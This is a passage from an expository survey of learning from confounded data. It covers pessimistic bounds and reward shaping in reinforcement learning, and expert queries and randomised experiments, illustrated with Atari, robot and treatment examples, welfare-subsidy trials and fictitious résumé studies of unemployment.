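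V_low(s) is the highest Q_low(s, a) over actions, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. When the demonstrator took action a, the learner uses the logged outcome. When the demonstrator took a different action, the learner assumes that a would have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst state. Assuming the highest reward and the best state instead gives an upper bound. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this upper bound to guide a learner that can explore.

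For the flare-ups, the equation gives a worst-case value of 3.75 for never treating and 2.7 for always treating, so the learner chooses never to treat. The guarantee holds, but the learner gets 5.5 when always treating would have given 7.0.

To apply the equation to images, Li and colleagues trained a deep network, Causal-DQN, on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator aims for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the recorded data than they are. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 after a million steps. Ordinary deep Q-learners averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, whether they learned from the same demonstrations or by playing with the masked screen.

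The choice of tests probably explains part of these results. The learners that played for themselves usually began to improve only after three million steps, so the comparison stopped before they had learned much. In Pong, the researchers hid parts of the screen that a player doesn't need to win. The opponent's position also persists from frame to frame, whereas the equation assumes a new hidden variable at every step. And because the bound multiplies an action's recorded value by how often the demonstrator took it, it favors the demonstrator's usual actions. Some of the gain may come from staying close to a good player, which the main comparison didn't test because it included no behavioral cloning.

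The bound is uninformative for continuous actions, because the demonstrator takes any exact action with probability zero. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a classifier to detect whether an action resembles the demonstrator's. If it doesn't, the learner uses the lowest estimate from several value networks. On 25 robot manipulation tasks, where the demonstrator knew the exact state and the learner saw images, the average success rate was 21% higher than with the unmodified method.

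Bounds may not explain this improvement. Each value network learns from the confounded log with the ordinary Bellman backup, so with unlimited data the networks should agree on the same biased values. Their disagreement therefore measures a shortage of data more than confounding. The researchers chose this substitute partly to avoid excessive pessimism, and they found that using fewer networks generally worked better.

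Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that similar actions have similar outcomes. Their model allows for worse outcomes the further an action is from the one the demonstrator chose. In one of their tasks, a short route to the goal passes beside lava and a long route is safe. The demonstrator can see the wind and takes the short route only when it is safe to move, so the log contains almost no accidents. A standard method learned to take the short route and succeeded 51% of the time, while the pessimistic learner took the long route and succeeded 92% of the time.

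In a second maze, the short route crossed three swamp cells, each of which trapped the learner with probability 0.3. The pessimistic learner succeeded in every attempt, while the standard method succeeded in 35%, about the chance of crossing all three cells. The gap was smaller with a four-legged robot, where the pessimistic learner succeeded in 82% of attempts and the standard method in 63%. In that test, the pessimistic learner also had some experimental data that a log would not contain, from runs in which the researchers forced the robot to cross when the demonstrator would have waited.

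### Disagreement between compatible worlds

Alizée Pace and colleagues proposed a less extreme form of pessimism in 2023. They train several models of the environment that all fit the log but make different assumptions about hidden confounding. They call the variation in a policy's value across these models delphic uncertainty, and their learner avoids actions for which it is high. In the treatment example, one such model has the true severities and another has no confounder at all. Both reproduce the log exactly, but only one implies that treatment helps. More data would reduce ordinary statistical uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty.

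Pace and colleagues report improvements on a simulated sepsis benchmark and apply the method to real health records. The method does not need Λ, but its result depends on which compatible models training finds. If all of them resemble the model without a confounder, the measured disagreement will be small and the learner will assign high confidence to the wrong treatment.

### Bounds on state dependence

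The calculation for the hospital also applies to a past choice. In the earlier two-type population without habits, half chose 1 last period, and 82% of those chose it again. If someone had forced everyone to choose 1 last period, between 41% and 91% would choose 1 now. If someone had forced everyone to choose 0, between 9% and 59% would choose 1 now. The average effect of the past choice is therefore between −18 and +82 percentage points, a range that includes both the true effect of zero and the 64 points that a single Markov chain implies.

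Assumptions about how people behave over time narrow this range. Alexander Torgovitsky (2019) gives each person two potential outcomes in each period, one following unemployment and one following work, and uses linear programming to find every level of state dependence that fits the data and a chosen set of assumptions. For American men with a high-school education, he estimated that state dependence accounts for at least 30 to 40% of the persistence in unemployment over four months, without assuming a particular distribution for their hidden differences. This is stronger evidence of a real effect than Heckman's imprecise estimates for married women, although it concerns a different group and a much shorter interval.

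Bo Honoré and Elie Tamer (2006) assume more: fixed types and a known distribution of shocks. They leave the distribution of types and its link to the first recorded choice unrestricted. They show that the data often do not determine the exact strength of habit, but the range of possible values is often very small. For example, in the earlier population with two fixed types and a genuine habit, choosing 1 raises the log odds of choosing it again by about 2.0. With three choices per person, a logit model with an unrestricted distribution of types can fit the data if the habit is between about 1.6 and 2.2. With a fourth choice, Chamberlain's method would give a single value. Both results require fixed types. For the earlier drifting population, which has no habit, the range excludes the true value of zero.

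Mbakop (2023), in *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models*, allows each person's shocks to be correlated over time in any way, provided that they have the same distribution in every period. The data then yield inequalities instead of equations. For example, suppose past choices have no effect on current ones, and consider women who had another child in a year when local wages rose by a dollar an hour. If fewer of them worked after these changes than before, another child must reduce the inclination to work by more than the extra dollar increases it.

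Mbakop's algorithm finds all such inequalities for a given model, including models where past choices matter. Applying it showed that earlier bounds on state dependence by Pakes and colleagues were wider than necessary. The algorithm becomes slow as the number of periods and options grows, and it can't use the stronger assumption that shocks are independent and identically distributed.

### Reporting the range or acting on it

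An economist can report the range as the final result. Torgovitsky's lower bound is useful by itself because it rules out the explanation that unemployment persists only because of differences between people. For policy evaluation, the 2026 review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and otherwise collecting data that would resolve the confounding. But when a learner has to act despite the remaining uncertainty, most of the methods above choose the action with the best worst-case outcome.

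That rule can be overcautious. In the treatment example it chooses to treat no one, so 55% of patients recover, although the doctor already achieves 64.5%. In 2018 Kallus and Zhou proposed choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. If the baseline is to let the doctor decide, neither treating everyone nor treating no one is sure to do better, so the hospital should keep the doctor. Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the better of those two rules. The hospital would then treat 39.5% of patients at random, and 60.9% of all patients would recover, which is better than treating no one but worse than letting the doctor decide.

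Caution gives up less when a safe option exists, as in the maze with lava. More information can also narrow the bounds. If patients are assigned at random to the cautious or the keen doctor, the interval for treating everyone must fit both doctors' logs, which narrows it from 27–77% to 36–76%. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tests treatment rules based on bounds from an instrument. In its simulations, these rules held up much better than ordinary regression as confounding increased. But even the ideal worst-case rule gradually got worse, because stronger confounding widened the bounds.

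Knowledge about the treatment can help more than a limit on confounding. Suppose doctors are sure that the drug never prevents a recovery. Then every patient who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it, so between 64.5% and 77% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. Treating everyone would therefore do at least as well as the doctor did, whatever she knew about her patients.

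The other common objection is that Λ and Γ cannot be estimated from the log, because both describe how choices depend on something nobody recorded. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions and reporting the value at which the conclusion would change. In the treatment example that value is a Λ of 1.84, which corresponds to treating some patients with a given chart 65% of the time and others 35%. Even a doctor who doesn't know her own Λ could probably say whether her decisions vary by more than that among patients whose charts look the same.

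## Experiments, expert queries and interaction with the environment

An analyst who can ask a doctor about her past decisions can often also ask what she would do with the next patient, or change which patients get treatment. Both supply data that no log contains, but each removes only some of the links through which a hidden variable biases what a learner infers.

Setting the state stops the hidden variable from influencing where a decision takes place. When someone places the quadcopter 1 metre right of the line, the average step is half a metre left, which matches the pilot's rule. But the wind still acts on every flight, so the individual steps are either half a metre right or one and a half metres left.

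Setting a past action removes the hidden variable's influence only on that action. In the two-type population, people forced to choose 1 still choose according to their type the next time.

Asking the expert what to do removes the influence of anything that interferes between the expert's intention and the recorded action, but not the influence of whatever shapes the intention. It also doesn't show whether the expert's choice works. Finding that out requires setting the action itself, as in a trial that assigns patients to treatment by coin toss.

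### What the expert's answers contain

In each round of DAgger, the learner acts with its current policy, the expert says what to do in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. De Haan and colleagues reduced the number of expert queries by asking only about states where their candidate policies disagreed.

If the expert doesn't know about the noise, it doesn't affect the answers. A pilot asked what to do when 1 metre to the right says to steer half a metre left, which is E[a | do(s)]. In the linear example with persistent noise, an expert asked about state 2 answers 1, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. The learner doesn't need an instrumental variable or to know how long the noise lasts, but it has to record the action the expert intends. If it gives the pilot the controls and logs the heading actually flown, the data will again include the effect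 of the wind.

An expert who knows the context gives answers that depend on it. A learner that can't see the context fits the average of those answers, which is the right average for a learner that acts on its own history. In the five-armed bandit, ignoring feedback, demonstrators who have just pulled arm 3 pull it again 81% of the time, because they usually knew it was correct. When a learner pulls arm 3 at random and then asks the demonstrator what to do, the demonstrator names arm 3 20% of the time. The learner's choice didn't depend on the context, so the answers match the formula that treats its actions as interventions.

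The airline's pricing staff would give answers that reflect the season but not the fluctuations in costs, which is what the learner needs.

Querying experts can also give worse results than cloning. In the example of the two equivalent drugs that work only if the patient stays on the same one, a learner that clones whole histories will correctly renew its first prescription. If it asks a doctor instead, half of the doctors name the other drug because they prefer it, so the learner learns to switch half of the time. Doctors would avoid this if they checked the earlier prescription instead of answering from habit.

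### Actions the expert never needs

Averaging over contexts fails more seriously when the learner must act to find out what the expert already knows. Suppose a patient has one of two equally common infections. The right drug cures everyone and the wrong one cures nobody. The doctor has learned which infection it is through an unrecorded conversation with the patient. A laboratory test would also identify it, but the delay would lower the cure rate to 95%.

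The doctor never orders the test, so she never mentions it in her answers. She names one drug in half of them and the other drug in the rest. A learner trained on these answers prescribes at random and cures 50% of patients, whereas testing first would cure 95%. Asking her about more patients doesn't help. The problem doesn't arise in the bandit, because every pull produces feedback even if the learner wasn't seeking it.

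Viano and colleagues distinguish DAgger from methods in which the learner observes how well the expert would do after each action. This feedback would not solve the problem either. The doctor would rate each drug at 50% on average and the test at 95%, since she would prescribe the right drug the next day. But she would also rate waiting a day without a test at 95%, because she already knows the infection, so the learner couldn't tell from her ratings that testing is better than waiting.

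A better remedy is to show the expert only what the learner sees. A doctor who had the chart but had not talked to the patient would order the test. Her decisions would be worse than those she makes in her own practice, but they would suit a learner who also has only the chart.

### Randomised starting states

If an experimenter chooses the first state of each record, that state carries no information about the hidden variable. This solves the initial conditions problem, but the hidden variable can still affect the actions that follow.

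Suppose an experimenter sets everyone's first choice in the two-type population by coin toss and then records three free choices. Whatever the coin showed, 50% of people choose 1 at their first free choice, so regressing that choice on the assigned one correctly gives a slope of zero. In each later pair, both choices depend on the person's type, so the slope returns to 0.64. Pooling all three pairs gives a slope of 0.43, and with ten free choices the pooled slope is 0.58.

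Because the start is random, the analyst can measure habit without modeling types by comparing only the first free choices. The analyst can also fit a mixture model that assumes types are unrelated to the first state. That assumption fails for ordinary records, but the random start makes it true here, so the fitted model has two types and no habit.

Similarly, starting each quadcopter flight at a random position removes the correlation between wind and position for only one step. After that, the wind has moved the quadcopter, so its position is correlated with the wind again.

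### A subsidy for leaving welfare

Economists can't usually force people to work, but they can change the incentive at random. *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers* (Card and Hyslop, 2005) analyses the Self-Sufficiency Project, a Canadian experiment with single parents who had been on welfare for about a year or more. Between 1992 and 1995, the project offered a random half of them a subsidy that typically doubled the payoff from working. Those who started a full-time job within a year of the offer could collect the subsidy for three years, in any month when they worked full time.

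| Months since random assignment | Control group on welfare (%) | Everyone offered the subsidy (%) | Those who qualified (%) | Those who did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 27.2 | 85.6 |
| 36 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 27.6 | 74.8 |
| 60 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 69 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 25.4 | 55.0 |

The effect of the offer peaked at 14 percentage points in month 15. By month 52, all payments had ended and the two groups' employment rates had converged. By month 69, the groups had the same welfare rate.

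The last two columns show how easily confounding can return inside an experiment. The offer was assigned at random, but recipients chose whether to qualify for the subsidy, and the 34% who did were better educated and more likely to be working already. In month 36 their welfare rate was 38 percentage points below the control group's. Card and Hyslop estimate that about 20 of those points would have been there without the subsidy. A simple calculation supports this estimate. If the offer affected only those who qualified, its overall effect of 6.6 points in month 36 implies an average effect on them of 6.6/0.34, or about 19 points, and the other 19 points are due to selection.

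Their model is a logit with hidden types and effects of welfare status in the last two months. Everyone in the sample was on welfare in the month of random assignment and the month before, so all records begin in the same state and the initial conditions problem doesn't arise. The estimated dependence from month to month is very strong. A person of average type who has been on welfare for two months has a 97% chance of being on it next month. The model implies that this chance would be 10% if the same person had been off welfare for two months.

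This is compatible with the absence of a long-run effect, because true state dependence can be large over a month and still be negligible over several years. If those two probabilities applied every month, the effect of pushing someone off welfare once would shrink by 13% a month, leaving about a fifth of it after a year and 4% after two. The absence of a long-run effect therefore counts against Phelps's argument that temporary help has lasting benefits, at least for this group, but it doesn't show that past choices have no effect.

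The wage data support a similar conclusion, but more weakly. Among people with a reported wage in month 52, each extra year of work since the experiment began was associated with wages about 5% higher. Using the random offer as an instrument, Card and Hyslop estimated the effect at −3%, with a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that the 5% association arose because people with better prospects had worked more, but the estimate is slightly too imprecise to rule out a 5% gain.

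The experiment measures the combined effect of extra work through skills, tastes and employers' opinions. This effect can be measured cleanly only after the payments stop, because until then the subsidy itself is a reason to work. The subsidy also led to little extra work. By month 52, people offered it had worked only 0.28 years more than the control group, and most of the extra jobs paid close to the minimum wage.

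Some evidence does point to persistence. When Card and Hyslop let part of the subsidy's effect outlast the payments in their model, they estimated that 43% of it did, but this version fitted the final months worse and they rejected it. *The Dynamic Effects of an Earnings Subsidy for Long-Term Welfare Recipients* (Card and Hyslop, 2009) studied a companion experiment with new welfare applicants and found that the effect outlasted the payments but decayed.

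### Invented job applicants

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, isolated how employers respond to a long spell out of work. They sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to some 3,000 advertised jobs, mostly in sales, customer service and office work, in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned each applicant's employment status and, for the unemployed, the length of the current spell, from 1 to 36 months.

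Employers called back about 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month and 4% of those who had been out for eight. After eight months, further unemployment made almost no difference. Hidden differences between applicants cannot explain the drop in callbacks, because the researchers assigned the length of unemployment at random and employers saw only the résumé.

The employers' reasoning nevertheless depends on such differences. A long spell of unemployment usually means that other firms have already turned the applicant down, so it is evidence of a fault that the résumé doesn't show. Kroft and colleagues found that the penalty was larger where jobs were easier to find. This explanation predicts that pattern, because failing to find work is weaker evidence of such a fault when few firms are hiring, whereas loss of skills would not readily produce it.

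Spurious dependence across applicants thus leads to true dependence for each one. A person who is out of work by bad luck gets fewer interviews because long spells are usually a bad sign. Kroft and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the usual practice of treating state dependence and heterogeneity as separate quantities. That goes a little too far, because the question of what would happen to the same person after a shorter spell still has a definite answer, and their experiment gives part of it. Their argument does show that the answer depends on the mix of people in the market, so it could change if the mix did.

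The experiment provides no evidence about skills, motivation or effort in looking for work, because its applicants are invented. It also doesn't measure job offers. J-PAL, in *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, adds that the results apply most directly to young people with little experience.

### Letting a confounded log guide exploration

A learner that can try things for itself doesn't need the log to be right, since its own actions are interventions. It may still learn faster with a hint about where to look. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, turn a confounded log into such hints by reward shaping, which replaces the reward r with

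r + β φ(s') − φ(s)

where φ(s), the potential, is a guess at how promising a state is. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except at the start and the end. If φ is zero at the end, shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. This is the freedom that prevents analysts from recovering a unique reward from behaviour, put to use. A bad potential can slow the learner down but doesn't change what it should eventually learn.

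They use the assumption-free upper bound on each state's value, described earlier, as φ. If there are several logs, they take the lowest bound. An overestimate leads the learner to try a state and discover its actual value, whereas an underestimate might keep the learner from trying it.

Their example is a walking robot that does slightly better from a stable posture (value 5.5) than from an unstable one (5.0). A skilled demonstrator senses the step needed to recover balance, so both postures appear to have a value of 10 in its log. In a clumsy demonstrator's log, the stable posture appears worse (−42) than the unstable one (−23). The bound gives 9.5 for the stable posture and 9.0 for the unstable one, which are too high but in the right order. In general, valid upper bounds can still rank states wrongly.

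Li and colleagues prove that, for actions that the bound helps to rule out, shaping makes a limit on the reward lost during learning grow with the fifth power of the episode's length instead of the sixth. They also tested shaping in grid worlds with a hidden wind. Where the wind could blow the learner into lava, potentials taken directly from the confounded logs drew it towards a risky route that only a demonstrator who sensed the wind could use, while the bound led it efficiently to the safe route. In a grid without lava, the bound was no better than the other potentials. The learner without shaping is a poor baseline in these tests, because its method assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and the grids had negative ones.

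Juliani and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots by hiding some sensor readings from the learner. The learner did better with shaping than without it in 15 of 18 tests, but the median gain was only 9%. The table compares rewards in four of the tests and includes a learner with memory but no shaping.

| Robot and hidden reading | No shaping | Shaping with bounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
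| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 304 | 305 | 460 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 |

In HalfCheetah, memory helped far more than shaping, probably because recent readings reveal the missing angle. Shaping can speed up the search for a good policy, but it can't supply the missing information. But on the more complicated robots, the learner with memory often failed to learn anything useful. Results also varied a lot between runs. The guarantee no longer strictly applies, because the potential may not be an upper bound. To handle continuous actions, the researchers averaged over the demonstrator's actions instead of using the best action, and they searched only nearby states.

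### Cost, safety and forced actions

The main limit on queries is often the expert's time. Viano and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries their interactive method needs, and this bound grows 16-fold each time the acceptable loss of reward halves. In their small experiments, though, ten rounds of queries were enough for useful results. An economic experiment can be much more expensive. A single mother in New Brunswick who qualified for the Canadian subsidy could collect up to $29,412.

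The safety of these methods depends on who acts in the environment. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner reaches, so a partly trained driving policy has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them. Reward shaping preserves the best policy but doesn't prevent accidents during training. Both methods are easy to justify in a simulator but hard to justify on a road or a hospital ward, unless a person can take over in time. Asking an expert about recorded states avoids this danger, but those may not be the states in which the learner needs help.

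A forced action may also differ from a chosen one. Someone may learn less from a job they took to qualify for a subsidy than from one they wanted. Such experiments measure the effect of the experimenter's intervention on the people who responded to it. A government considering the same subsidy needs to know this effect, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen if people found better jobs by themselves.
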